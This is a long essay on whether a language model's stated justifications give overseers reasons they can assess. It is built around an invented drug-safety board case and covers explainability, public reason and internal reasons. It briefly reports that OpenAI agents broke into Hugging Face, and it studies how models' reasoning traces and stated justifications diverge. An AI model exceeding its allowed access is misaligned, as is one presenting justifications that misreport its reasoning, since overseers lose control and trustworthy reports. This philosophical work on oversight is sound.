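# Whether an AI model's stated justifications count as reasons for overseers who lack its background assumptions

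## What is an overseer asking for when it asks a model why?

People who must answer for a decision made with the help of an AI model usually ask the model why it recommends what it does. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, answer readily, and the answer tends to come in the form of an argument, with some facts followed by a conclusion. Like any argument, it relies on background assumptions, which are the facts, concepts, standards of inference and values that it uses without stating them. A reader who doesn't share these assumptions may understand every sentence and still be unable to judge whether the conclusion holds. Overseers, meaning the people and institutions that must decide whether to accept, correct or stop what a model does, can easily be in this position. Whether the model has then given them a reason depends partly on what counts as a reason and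 partly on how models work.

Suppose a national drug-safety board uses a language model to read hospital records and reports of side effects. The model recommends withdrawing a chronic pain drug from patients with reduced kidney function and leaving it on sale for everyone else. In support, it cites a pattern among the patients with reduced kidney function. In some of them, blood potassium dips slightly in the third week of treatment and returns to normal by the fifth, and those patients are more likely to develop a dangerous heart rhythm some months later. Nobody on the board recognises the dip as a warning sign. The board's cardiologist has seen hundreds like it and has always ignored them, because she considers a reading that corrects itself harmless. Patients with reduced kidney function have few other painkillers they can safely take, so the board asks the model why it recommends withdrawing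 this one. The model describes the same pattern at greater length.

### Explanation and justification

The board's question is ambiguous. The members may want an explanation of what produced the recommendation. For example, the model might give potassium readings a lot of weight because its training data contained many articles about potassium and the heart. Or they may want a justification, which would give the considerations that support the recommendation, such as that the dip predicts heart trouble bad enough to outweigh the pain relief. AI researchers have not settled on definitions of the two words, as *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) points out, and a developer can easily supply an explanation when an overseer wanted a justification, or the reverse.

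Even a complete record of how a model produced an output can be useless to the person asking why. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system has given her a credit score of 550 out of 1000. She asks what the number means, what makes it mean that, and which considerations about her led to it. The bank shows her the whole computation, in which a list of about 100,000 integers passes through ten layers of 128 artificial neurons with about 150,000 connections between them. She points at one number in the middle, 13,483, and asks what it has to do with her creditworthiness. The bank can't tell her. It can find her income in the input list, but it can't say how the system assessed it. Suppose the bank could answer, and Lucie learned that she had lost points for following fans of French film on Twitter. She would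 then have an explanation of her score but no justification for it, and she would probably have grounds for complaint.

Engineers have built tools that give shorter explanations. One of the best known, LIME, takes a single decision by a complicated model, fits a simple linear model around it, and reports the simple model's weights as the factors behind the decision. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, object that the simple model can match the complicated one near a single decision but not everywhere, so the weights that account for one applicant's refused loan will not account for the next applicant's. Even if such a tool correctly told the drug board that the potassium reading in week three contributed most to the advice, the members would learn nothing new about whether the dip is dangerous. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues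 more generally that the contributions of input features do not automatically amount to a legal or ethical justification. It also treats an account of how someone can get the outcome corrected and an account of who approved it as separate kinds of explanation, and a patient who loses the drug might care more about those than about the potassium reading.

### Normative and motivating reasons

Philosophers draw a related distinction between normative and motivating reasons. A normative reason is, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" doing something. A motivating reason is the consideration on which someone actually acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. If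 she acts on that reason, it is also her motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband owns a low-sugar drinks company. Her motivating reason is not a normative reason for a minister to tax anything, though the tax may still be a good idea.

In the drug case, the link between the dip and later heart trouble is a normative reason for withdrawal if the link is real. It is the model's motivating reason only if language models can act on considerations and this model acted on this one. The story about the training data explains the advice without being either kind of reason. Similarly, Othello's false belief that Desdemona was unfaithful explains why he killed her, but his motivating reason was her supposed infidelity, and he had no normative reason to kill her.

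Babic and his co-authors build their case on this distinction. They argue that tools like LIME are supposed to provide motivating reasons but fail to, whereas a justification needs only normative reasons, which people can supply without examining the model's inner workings. Their main analogy is an appeal court, where a judge upholds a trial judge's ruling if the written reasons are sound. She does not ask whether the trial judge, a former prosecutor, secretly favours the police, though evidence of a bribe would matter.

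The analogy suits a board that can judge the reasons in front of it. An appeal judge has the same legal training as the judge below, and can tell a sound argument from a bad one by reading it. The drug board can't, so it has some reason to ask what moved the model. If the advice turned out to come from a rumour in a patients' forum, the members would rightly trust it less. Babic and colleagues reply to worries of this kind that machines have no readily discernible motivations and "are only useful or not useful". That reply helps where users find out how things went. But once the board withdraws the drug, no patient in the group takes it, and the board loses its most direct way of learning whether the dip would have led to anything. The justifications these writers defend also come from people. They doubt that anyone should hand moral reasoning over to a machine, so on their view the model's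 argument would be at most material for a justification that the board must write itself.

The board may have two texts from the model. Many current models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. This can differ from the stated justification, which is the explanation the model then gives readers to support its output. Suppose the trace begins with a remark in the board's own instructions that the chair is worried about kidney patients, and the dip in the records comes up only afterwards. The stated justification mentions the dip but not the chair's worry. A member who wants to know whether the dip is dangerous can ignore the trace, because it doesn't change the dip's value as a predictor. But the trace is important evidence about whether the model would have looked for trouble in some other group of patients, if a member wants to know that. Neither text is the computation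 itself, so researchers have to measure how closely each one reports what produced the output, which they call its faithfulness.

### What the board might be missing

The simplest possibility is that nobody on the board recognises the dip because the members lack data. The model has read records from forty hospitals, while the board has seen records from three. The dip is fairly common in those three, but too few patients went on to develop heart trouble for anyone to connect the two. Any cardiologist with the full set of records would see the link in an afternoon. In this case the model's argument is missing only premises, which the board can get by asking for the files.

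Suppose instead that the board has every file but lacks a concept. The model has picked out a dip in potassium with a particular timing, together with small shifts in a dozen other readings. Medicine has no word for this combination, so the model uses the nearest English phrase, "a dip in potassium". The members check the charts and find many dips that the model doesn't count, and they can't work out how these differ from the ones it does. More files wouldn't help them tell the two apart.

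Or perhaps the members can pick out the pattern but refuse to act on it because they use a different standard of evidence. Their rules require a trial, or at least a hypothesis written down before anyone looked at the data, and the model found the dip by searching. The rules guard against chance findings. If a model tests a thousand meaningless patterns and each has a one in twenty chance of looking significant by luck, about fifty will. The model may have corrected for this with its own method, but the board does not accept that method, and applying it to more records won't change the members' minds.

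Finally, the model and the board may agree on the facts but weigh harms differently. Suppose the group has 10,000 patients, and withdrawal would prevent four deaths a year but leave nearly all the other patients in more pain. The model treats this as a clear case for withdrawal, but the board thinks an adult in severe pain may reasonably accept a 4 in 10,000 yearly risk of death. No record, definition or trial will resolve this disagreement. Similarly, Babic and his co-authors say that the descriptive facts on which developers train a model cannot determine which ethical principle anyone should adopt.

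Real disputes will often mix these, and a board can misjudge which one it is in. Members who lack a concept may think they lack data and spend a year collecting records. It is also possible that the dip is a fluke, the model is wrong, and the board is missing nothing. This may look just like the other cases to the members, since in all of them the model keeps citing a consideration they can't see the point of.

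### Who the overseers are

In late 2026 several kinds of overseer are in the drug board's position, and they tend to lack different things. A company's own safety board is closest to the model and can usually get the data if it asks. Outside auditors get what the company agrees to show them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI offers them source code, training data and conversations with its researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security or intellectual property, and will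 choose which staff Apollo can talk to. An auditor in that position may lack data and not know what is missing.

Regulators usually know less about the technology than the companies whose claims they check. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and has government bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that oversight is arranged this way because the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise.

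Overseers also use models to oversee other models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days on site investigating. They had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that these agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. A drug board that asked a second model to check the first could end up with two arguments it cannot assess.

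### What "count as a reason" can mean

Suppose the board does withdraw the drug. In one sense, the model's answer was a reason for the board if reading it led the members to change their votes. That is a fact about the members' psychology, and a confident but false answer could have had the same effect.

It can also mean that the answer was evidence for the board. Suppose the model has issued twenty earlier warnings about other drugs and sixteen proved correct. Its recommendation to withdraw this drug then makes it more likely that withdrawal is right. The board has a reason to rely on the model, in the sense of evidence that it is probably right, even if the members don't understand the grounds for its recommendation. This evidence doesn't depend on the potassium dip. If the track record covers recommendations made without arguments as well as those made with them, a one-word answer would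 have given the members the same evidence.

The most demanding meaning is that the answer gave the board grounds it can itself assess and cite. The members investigate the dip, conclude that it predicts heart trouble, and write this into their decision, where the manufacturer can try to refute it. Babic and his co-authors see this as a check on power, because anyone who must state a justification gives other people something to scrutinise. If the decision reads "the model advised this and it is usually right", other people can scrutinise only the model's track record.

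Drug boards are used to acting without a full understanding, but that doesn't make the demanding meaning too demanding. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol, which doctors have trusted for decades although nobody fully knows its mechanism. They say that clinical trials and credible institutions earn a medicine such trust. A board that approves a drug because of its trials has grounds of its own, since it can assess the trials and cite them. In the invented case, the members have no trial of the dip, and some of them could not even pick it out on a chart.

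Philosophers disagree about how much of this is part of what a reason is. Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star have proposed that a reason to act simply is evidence that you ought to act. If they are right, the model's track record already gives the board a normative reason, and being able to assess the dip is an additional benefit. Others ask whether a fact can bear on what you ought to do when you have no access to it. In an example of Judith Thomson's, flipping your light switch will badly burn your neighbour through a coincidence that nobody could foresee. Given all the facts, you ought to leave the switch alone, but given only what you know, you may flip it. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the perspectivist view, only facts within your perspective, such as those you know or reasonably believe, bear on what you ought to do.

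If the dip does come before heart trouble, then relative to all the facts, the board has had a reason to withdraw the drug since before anyone built the model. A perspectivist would say that the dip began to bear on the board's decision only when it came within the members' perspective. The model's output has now described it to them twice in plain words. It is harder to say whether that was enough to bring it within their perspective, because they cannot evaluate the claim about potassium, but the model's record gives them some reason to believe it.

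## Can a language model give reasons at all?

The drug board has read the model's account of the potassium dip twice, and its members have treated it much like advice from a consultant. Some philosophers think this is a mistake, because giving a reason takes more than producing a sentence that states one. A consultant who tells the board that the dip is dangerous has to answer the cardiologist's objections or withdraw the claim. On this view, a language model does neither.

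### Giving and asking for reasons

The view draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons. Muhammad explains the game in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*. Someone who asserts a claim takes on a commitment and allows other people to keep score. They can hold her to the claim and to whatever follows from it, and they can ask what entitles her to it. If the claim conflicts with something else she has said, she may lose her entitlement and have to repair or withdraw one of the claims. A reason for a claim is a further claim that can entitle someone to it.

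What follows from a claim depends on what else people believe. In Brandom's example, someone says of a berry, "it's red". If the berry is a raspberry, it's probably ripe, but a red blackberry is unripe. Similarly, when the board hears that a patient's potassium is back to normal, the cardiologist concludes that the patient is fine, while the model still predicts heart trouble. Speakers can also commit themselves to more than they realise, since other people may draw consequences the speaker never thought of.

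In November 2025 Muhammad tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet against this standard by asking whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model answered that they can provide genuine comfort and that regulation would be better than a ban. Muhammad then asked it to reconsider in more loaded terms, such as "commodification of intimacy". It recommended stricter regulation and pointed out that governments regulate social media and dating apps without banning them, but it didn't explain why this kind of exploitation should lead only to regulation. Muhammad then told it to suppose that long-term studies had found worse mental health among users. It agreed that this would conflict with its claim about comfort and make a ban easier to defend, but it never said that the claim was false. Muhammad concludes that the model was better at describing how a speaker should revise a view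 than at revising its own.

Three prompts to one model are weak evidence, and the last prompt seems a little unfair. Nobody had shown the model any studies, and a careful person asked to imagine some would probably also give a conditional answer. Muhammad concedes that people often fail to keep track of their commitments too.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that no test of behaviour could settle the question. Undertaking a commitment means holding a position in a practice where other people can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the consequences when they stop accepting your word. Behaviour can't establish that a model holds such a position, much as skill at arguing cases doesn't make someone a judge. Fenoglio considers experiments in which a researcher plants the representation of a concept inside a model and checks whether the model reports it. The results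 suggest that models have a limited and unreliable ability to report on their own internal states. But in Fenoglio's view, even a perfectly accurate report would not be a commitment, because only people decide whether it is correct and answer for what happens if they rely on it.

If people confer this standing, though, they could presumably confer it on a machine. A board might log every claim a model makes, challenge the doubtful ones, and stop using the model when its answers fail. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems a position in the practice. At present, it's hard to say what the model would lose if the board stopped using it, though its developer would lose a customer.

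Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion through ethics. When people pass on knowledge by giving their word, they normally care about getting things right for the listener. Almotahari calls this attitude discursive respect and argues that we owe it to anyone who shows it to us in a conversation. Because we don't owe it to present-day models, Almotahari concludes that they can't be showing it to us and so can't make assertions. Other philosophers compare chatbots to airport loudspeakers, from which passengers learn the same thing in the same way whether a person or a computer makes the announcement. Almotahari allows that we might learn from a model as we learn from a reliable clock, which doesn't give us its word.

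Someone convinced that models do cooperate could reverse this argument and conclude that we owe them respect. Almotahari also mentions that Herman Cappelen, who co-wrote *Making AI Intelligible*, has doubted whether assertion exists as a distinct kind of speech act. If it doesn't, models' inability to assert does not set them apart from people.

If the sceptics are right, the drug board can still use the model as it would a clock, and a good track record still gives the members a reason to rely on it. But they have nobody to refer objections to. If they had relied on a human toxicologist, they could send her a manufacturer's objections and she would have to reply. With the model, the members have to answer the objections themselves, and they can't defend a claim they don't understand.

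### Whether a model acts on reasons

A separate dispute concerns whether a machine can have motivating reasons that an explanation could report. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, say that it can. They use a deliberately loose definition, on which a system's motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in determining its output. The system need not be aware of the information or think about it.

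Baum and colleagues want such explanations because of cases like Herbert's. Herbert is a human resources manager who uses an AI system to rank job applicants. He puts April among the top three because she has good grades from Yale, relevant experience, a foreign language and a period of work abroad. The system leaves her out. It may be biased against Black women like April, or it may have detected that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his decision will be arbitrary whether he follows the system or not. Baum and colleagues accept that a track record could help, but Herbert's and the system's may be equally good, and it's hard to know afterwards whether a company hired the best applicant.

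Herbert and the system might disagree about the facts, such as how much experience April has, or agree on the facts but disagree about what they support. Suppose both know that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree and as a further reason against hiring her. Herbert, who has few scruples, thinks it shows that she comes from a useful family. If the only explanation he gets is that the system would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he still can't tell whether the bribe cancelled the value of her degree, counted against her, or both. Baum and colleagues therefore want explanations to include which facts counted for or against the recommendation, which strengthened or cancelled others, and how much weight each had.

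An explanation like this would help the drug board see where it disagrees with the model. The cardiologist discounts the dip in week three because of the return to normal in week five, and the model doesn't. Once she knows this, she can stop wondering whether it misread the charts, but she still doesn't know which of them is right. Herbert is better off, because he already understands why a company might avoid someone who will soon leave, and he can check the pattern against old personnel files. Baum and colleagues admit that explanations may fail when the recipient lacks background knowledge. If Herbert didn't know that models can discriminate, for example, he might not notice that an emphasis on April's zip code is suspicious. They suggest that someone else might then be responsible for failing to prepare him for the job.

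Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, defends reason-like explanations by comparing machines with people. He draws on Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Assuming that a chess computer knows the rules and wants to win helps us predict its next move, even if we know nothing about its circuits. We explain official decisions in the same way, for example by saying that a judge gave a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful, without describing her brain activity. Zerilli thinks an explanation of this form is often enough to assess whether an automated decision is justified, as long as it also tracks how the system behaves.

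Cappelen and Dever argue that what an AI system's outputs mean can depend on facts outside the system, including its history, so its words could be about potassium even if it has nothing like a human mind. This would answer someone who thinks the model's argument has no meaning, but not Fenoglio, since a leaflet about potassium is meaningful too, though a leaflet can't commit to anything.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues against both Baum and Zerilli that explainable AI methods such as LIME fail to reveal a system's reasons on either of the main philosophical theories of reason explanation. On the first theory, a reason explanation reports the causes or dispositions behind an action. But a motivating reason involves treating something as counting in favour of the action, and it's unclear how the internal states of an opaque model could amount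 to that. Cold air causes a thermostat to turn on the heating, but the thermostat doesn't regard the cold as a reason to heat the room. On the second theory, a reason explanation makes a decision look sensible from the decision-maker's perspective. This requires the decision-maker to have recognisable concerns and beliefs, and whoever gives the explanation to be able to answer further questions about why the decision-maker thought as it did. Graff denies that opaque models and the methods for explaining them meet these conditions. Graff thinks causal explanations would suit the models better, and that talk of reasons could lead users to rely on the models too much.

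A chatbot can meet the demand for answers to further questions more easily than a credit-scoring system can. The drug board can ask its model why a few deaths should outweigh a great deal of pain, and it will get an answer. The answer's accuracy is a question of faithfulness, which takes causal experiments to investigate. The worry about causes also applies to chatbots, and better engineering may not remove it. For instance, *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) presents a method that assigns "reason vectors" to artificial neurons, and reports that altering a neuron in light of its vector changes the output as expected. Graff could accept this result and still call the explanation causal.

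Zerilli's comparison may also miss a practical difference between people and machines. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* points out that people who give reasons then regulate their behavior to fit them. Once the cardiologist has told her colleagues that she ignores readings that correct themselves, she is under some pressure to ignore the next one or explain why she didn't. LIME puts no such pressure on the system it describes. A chatbot falls somewhere in between, because its earlier answers influence its later ones within a conversation, but a new conversation may begin without them.

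*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor 2023) argues that many of the purposes for which people want explanations from automated systems seem to require information about reasons. If the systems can't provide it, the claim that people have a right to an explanation is hard to defend. This would be less of a problem for the drug board if it could find out whether the dip justifies withdrawal without first deciding whether the model has reasons.

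### Good considerations without a speaker

Babic and his co-authors think a language model can give reasons. They sympathise with the philosopher Scott Robbins's proposal that we should demand an explanation of the decision, not of whoever made it.

A consideration can be a good one even when nobody vouches for it. Suppose the board's clerk finds the warning about potassium on an unsigned note inside a library book. Nobody can question the writer, who may have been joking, but that doesn't affect whether the dip in potassium predicts heart trouble. The board can investigate, and if the evidence holds up, a member can make the claim in her own name and defend it against the manufacturer. The board can do the same with a warning from a language model, without settling whether the model asserted anything.

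This middle view is compatible with much of what the sceptics say. Fenoglio also thinks that people determine whether a model's output counts as a reason or as evidence, and that they are responsible for how they use it. Which person or institution is legally responsible is a separate question. But the view requires that someone be able to take over the claim. If the board lacks only data, the cardiologist can do this after an afternoon with the files. If the model has found a pattern that nobody can identify on a chart, members can state the consideration only by repeating the model's words, and they will be able to answer few of the manufacturer's questions. They might then want the model to answer those questions itself.

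### Asking the model to defend itself

A model that can defend its argument might still be only imitating reasoning. Haas and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2026, call this the facsimile problem. A model can answer a moral question appropriately and give a sensible argument, but nothing in the design of language models guarantees that the process behind the answer resembles the reasoning in the text. Haas and colleagues therefore distinguish moral performance, which means producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They recommend that researchers test models adversarially, much as a teacher who suspects that a pupil has memorised a proof asks about the individual steps.

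Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, turned this recommendation into an experiment. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas from the MoralChoice benchmark in which the right action is unclear. For each dilemma they collected the reasoning trace that came before the verdict and the stated justification that came with it, and tested the two separately. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, first classified the types of argument in each text, using a catalogue by the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and his co-authors. Each type comes with critical questions, which the judge adapted to the dilemma and the model under test answered. If a model argued from the consequences of breaking a promise, for example, the questions might be how likely those consequences were and whether others supported the opposite choice.

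Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then scored each defence on whether its claims were reasonable to believe, whether they were relevant, and whether together they gave adequate grounds for the conclusion. They also gave each defence an overall score. Nine models, 200 dilemmas, two texts and two judges make 7,200 possible evaluations. The researchers had to leave out 400 because OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning, and lost another 22 to refusals and formatting errors, which left 6,778.

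On a scale where 0.5 means that a defence partly met the criteria and 1 means that it fully met them, the models averaged between 0.71 and 0.89. In 18.2% of cells, the judge gave the lowest mark on at least one criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for about two-thirds of these failures. Claude failed in 54.8% of its cells and Llama in 50.6%, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4, although some of Llama's failures occurred because it didn't follow the required answer format. The models' answers were nearly always relevant, and those that failed usually gave too little support for their conclusions. The weak defences were about as long as the others but contained more words like "might" and "perhaps".

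When pressed, the models tended to qualify their claims and seldom retracted them. Only 2.1% of cells received the lowest commitment score, which the judges gave for contradicting or abandoning the original argument. Brandom's standard requires a speaker to withdraw a claim once someone has defeated it, but these dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the scores don't show how often a model should have withdrawn. Henselmans and colleagues say that their scoring does not separate justified qualifications from evasive ones. They also cite their own related work, in which the same models failed tests of whether their moral verdicts were coherent, and conclude that being able to defend a verdict does not imply being able to keep it stable.

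The reasoning traces scored better than the stated justifications for all eight models whose reasoning the judges could read, on every criterion except the relevance of individual answers, where the difference was negligible. The other differences were small, about 0.02 to 0.04 on the same scale. Part of the advantage may come from the set-up. When a model defended its trace, the researchers pasted the trace back into the conversation, where the justification was already visible, so the model had two texts to work from, compared with one when it defended the justification. For Claude and Gemini, the "trace" was the company's summary of the reasoning, which may not match the original.

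The type of argument also changed between trace and justification in 20.5% of dilemmas for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 42% for Llama 3.3, and between those figures for the other six models. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the traces and 16% of the justifications, while arguments that recommend an action because it serves some value became less common. The researchers suspect that models recast their arguments in whatever form is easiest to defend briefly to a reader. A single judge model did all the labelling, so some of the changes may come from inconsistent labelling. If the effect is real, the drug board could spend a month disputing an estimate of four deaths a year when the argument in the trace was based on a duty to protect vulnerable patients.

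Henselmans and colleagues take the results as evidence against the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis, according to which an imitation should collapse when someone challenges its individual steps. The results are some evidence against it, but I wouldn't expect every imitation to collapse.

 

Language models learn from text that is full of objections and replies, so a model that can imitate an argument can probably also imitate a defence of it.

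The study also can't show that the defences would satisfy an outsider, because the judges were language models. The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, and no person checked those verdicts. A human reviewer settled the other 352 cases. Models trained on similar text may well share assumptions, so both judges could accept a premise that an overseer would want justified. GPT-5.4 was one of the judges and also had the highest average score, though the other judge, Claude, hardly ever disagreed with it about whether GPT-5.4's own defences had failed.

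In a potassium version of the experiment, a judge model would write the critical questions, and they might not include why a reading that corrects itself should worry anyone. Henselmans and colleagues want future tests to include the people a decision affects, who could accept or reject the model's answers. The drug board could let its cardiologist write the questions and score the answers. She would certainly raise the objection, but if the model's answer cited a pattern she had never learned to see, she would have trouble telling a good answer from a fluent bad one.

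## When is something a reason for a person who does not accept its premises?

After a month of this, the cardiologist might say that the dip may be a reason for the model but isn't one for her. If the dip does come before heart trouble, many people would think she was confused, since a fact that bears on patients' lives seems to be a reason for anyone who decides which drugs they can get. But philosophers have long disagreed about whether a consideration can be a reason for someone who isn't moved by it. They also disagree about which reasons people owe each other when one has power over the other.

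### Internal and external reasons

Much of the first disagreement goes back to Bernard Williams (1979), whose *Internal and external reasons* distinguishes two readings of a sentence like "he has a reason to join the army". On the internal reading, the sentence is true only if joining would serve something he already cares about, while on the external reading it can be true whatever he cares about. Williams uses an example from a Henry James story, in which Owen Wingrave's family urge him to become a soldier because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, however long he thought about it. Williams concludes that the family's claim, on the external reading, is false or incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else, such as that things would be better if he enlisted.

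Williams's condition for having a reason to act is that sound deliberation could lead a person to the action from the motivations she has now. Those motivations include loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation, and they needn't be selfish. Sound deliberation corrects any factual mistakes, and it can include imagining an outcome more vividly or working out which of two conflicting aims matters more. A person's reasons can therefore differ from what she wants at the moment. Someone who wants a gin and tonic and picks up a bottle of petrol, believing it is gin, has no reason to mix it with tonic, although he thinks he has. A person can also have a reason without knowing it, if she is ignorant of a fact that would move her.

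Williams argues that a reason must be something a person could act on. Family tradition could be Owen's reason for enlisting only once he had come to care about it. A defender of external reasons has to say that Owen could come to care by deliberating correctly. But he has no motivation to deliberate from, and if he had one, the reason would have been internal all along. A moving speech by his family might make him care, but he wouldn't have come to care by deliberating correctly.

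This gives the board little excuse for not listening to the model. The members care about patients' hearts, so if the dip is real and they came to believe in it, they would count it in favour of withdrawal. On Williams's view, they may well have this reason already. Missing data, a missing concept or a different standard of evidence would only keep them from learning the fact. Williams adds that the relevance of an unknown fact has to be "fairly close and immediate". Otherwise we should say only that the person would have a reason if she knew. Williams leaves open where the line falls, but a fact the members could learn from an afternoon with the files seems close enough, while a pattern that no human can pick out on a chart may not be.

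The four deaths a year are a reason for withdrawal even if the board weighs harms differently from the model. The board thinks the patients' pain is a stronger reason against withdrawal, but people often have reasons to do things that they have stronger reasons not to do. On Williams's view, a fact the model cited would give the board no reason at all only if the members couldn't be brought to care about it. Suppose the model pointed out that the factory making the drug poisons a river in another country, but the members, even after full reflection, cared nothing for people abroad. Williams could call them selfish or cruel, but he would deny that the poisoning gave them a reason to act.

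Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Williams himself described a husband who would not be moved to be nice to his wife however much he deliberated. Externalists say her needs still give him a reason, which he is unable to appreciate. Brunero's *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons* presents their reply as a distinction between whether a claim is true and whether it is rhetorically effective. Telling the husband about his wife's needs may achieve nothing, but they can still be a reason for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a milder example, in which someone will travel to Israel in six months and will regret not knowing any Hebrew. She seems to have a reason to study it now, even if she doesn't yet care about her future regrets.

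Kate Manne defends a form of internalism by looking at how people reason with each other. In her view, a person's reasons are the considerations that an ideal adviser, who is well informed and well disposed towards her, would be likely to mention when reasoning with her. The adviser wouldn't mention something she knew the person could never accept. Brunero answers that we also reason about people. Two friends can list the pros and cons of a third friend going to UCLA without asking which ones would impress him, and these look like reasons too. Similarly, officials at a foreign drug agency could discuss what the board ought to do and put the dip at the top of their list, knowing that the cardiologist would dismiss it.

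The board also has to decide what to believe, and here the externalists have an advantage, because reasons for belief don't seem to depend on what anyone wants. If a reliable friend tells you that a film ends tragically, you have a reason to believe it, even if you were hoping not to find out. It is less clear how much evidence is available to a person. Brunero compares two physicians who each give a patient a drug that the patient is allergic to. The first never looked carefully at the medical chart, and it's natural to say that she had conclusive reasons to believe the drug would do harm and missed them. The second was extremely thorough, but her patient had a rare reaction that nobody could have expected, so it would be odd to say that she had a reason to believe the drug would do harm.

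If the board lacks only data, it is like the first physician once the model mentions the files, because its members could ask for them. If it lacks a concept, it is like the second physician, because its members could not have seen the pattern in the charts, however careful they were, even if the charts had been in their cabinet for years.

A board's limitations can affect what it has reason to do. The encyclopedia discusses a squash player who has just lost and is so prone to anger that he might hit his opponent with his racquet. He has a reason not to cross the court to shake hands, although a fully rational version of him would not. Michael Smith therefore proposes that a person's reasons depend on what a fully rational version of her would want her actual self to do. A fully informed drug board could leave the painkiller on sale and stop it for each patient who showed the dip. The actual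 members can't tell which patients those are, so a fully informed board might want them to withdraw the drug from the whole group.

In *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, Queloz (2024) argues that Williams was describing how we make sense of a person's reasons, not giving that person a criterion to deliberate with. Members who treated it as a criterion would be asking whether they cared enough about heart trouble when they should be looking at the patients. Queloz also discusses Williams's suggestion that telling someone he has a reason can sometimes make it true, because if he wants the speaker's respect, he may start to care about what the speaker expects of him. A colleague could influence the cardiologist in this way, but a model probably couldn't unless she cared what it thought of her.

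The drug board's members might set the dip aside and act on the model's track record instead. Williams mentions people who act because they believe there is some reason to do so, without knowing what it is, often because they trust an authority. He calls these cases secondary to the basic case, in which a person acts on a particular consideration that she takes to be a reason. A patient who follows her doctor's advice may be in the secondary case, but her doctor is normally in the basic one. If no human can identify the pattern, the board may be relying on an authority when nobody is in the basic case, unless the model itself can act on considerations.

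### Reasons owed to others

Both internalists and externalists can therefore say that the dip is a reason for members who don't appreciate it. This won't be much comfort to a patient who asks why she has lost her painkiller. Theories of public reason are about people in her position. They hold that those who exercise political power must be able to justify it to the people subject to it, in terms those people can accept.

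The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* states the general principle that a coercive law is justified in a public if and only if each member of that public has sufficient reason to endorse it. A reason is sufficient for someone when some considerations support it and none defeat it. The same reason can be sufficient for one person but not another.

John Rawls, the best-known defender of public reason, thought that people who reason freely will go on disagreeing about religion and how to live, and that political power is always coercive. He concluded that citizens exercise this power properly only when they sincerely believe that others may reasonably accept the reasons they offer. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, he ties this condition to what he calls the criterion of reciprocity. He calls such reasoning public because it is the reasoning of free and equal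 citizens, its subject is the public good in fundamental matters of justice, and its content comes from conceptions of justice that meet the criterion.

A board member could apply a standard like this alone, by asking what other citizens could reasonably accept. Jürgen Habermas objected that Rawls worked out what justice requires apart from real deliberation. For Habermas, justifying a norm takes an actual discussion, in which anyone who makes a claim on other people submits it to their criticism. The participants may change their minds about their own interests as they talk. On his view, the drug board would have to hold something like a hearing, where patients and the manufacturer could challenge its grounds.

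### Three tests

Public reason theorists use three tests for reasons, listed in the encyclopedia from weakest to strongest. Suppose A offers a reason for or against a coercive law. The reason is intelligible if the members of the public regard it as justified for A by A's own evaluative standards. It is accessible if they all regard it as justified for A by common evaluative standards. It is shareable, or shared for short, if they regard it as justified for every member of the public, including A, by common standards.

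An atheist may find a believer's argument from scripture intelligible, because she can see that it follows from the text by the believer's rules of interpretation. Two scientists who use the same methods but favour different theories may have reasons that are accessible to each other but not shared.

Most theorists ask what people would accept if they were better informed and reasoned better, rather than what they would say in a survey, since people may refuse to agree out of laziness or confusion. These theorists disagree about how large the improvement should be. If we imagine the board's members with complete information and perfect reasoning, they will already have every record and every useful concept, so we will learn little about what the model has given the actual board. More moderate theorists imagine people who have adequate information but remain close enough to their actual selves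 to recognise the result.

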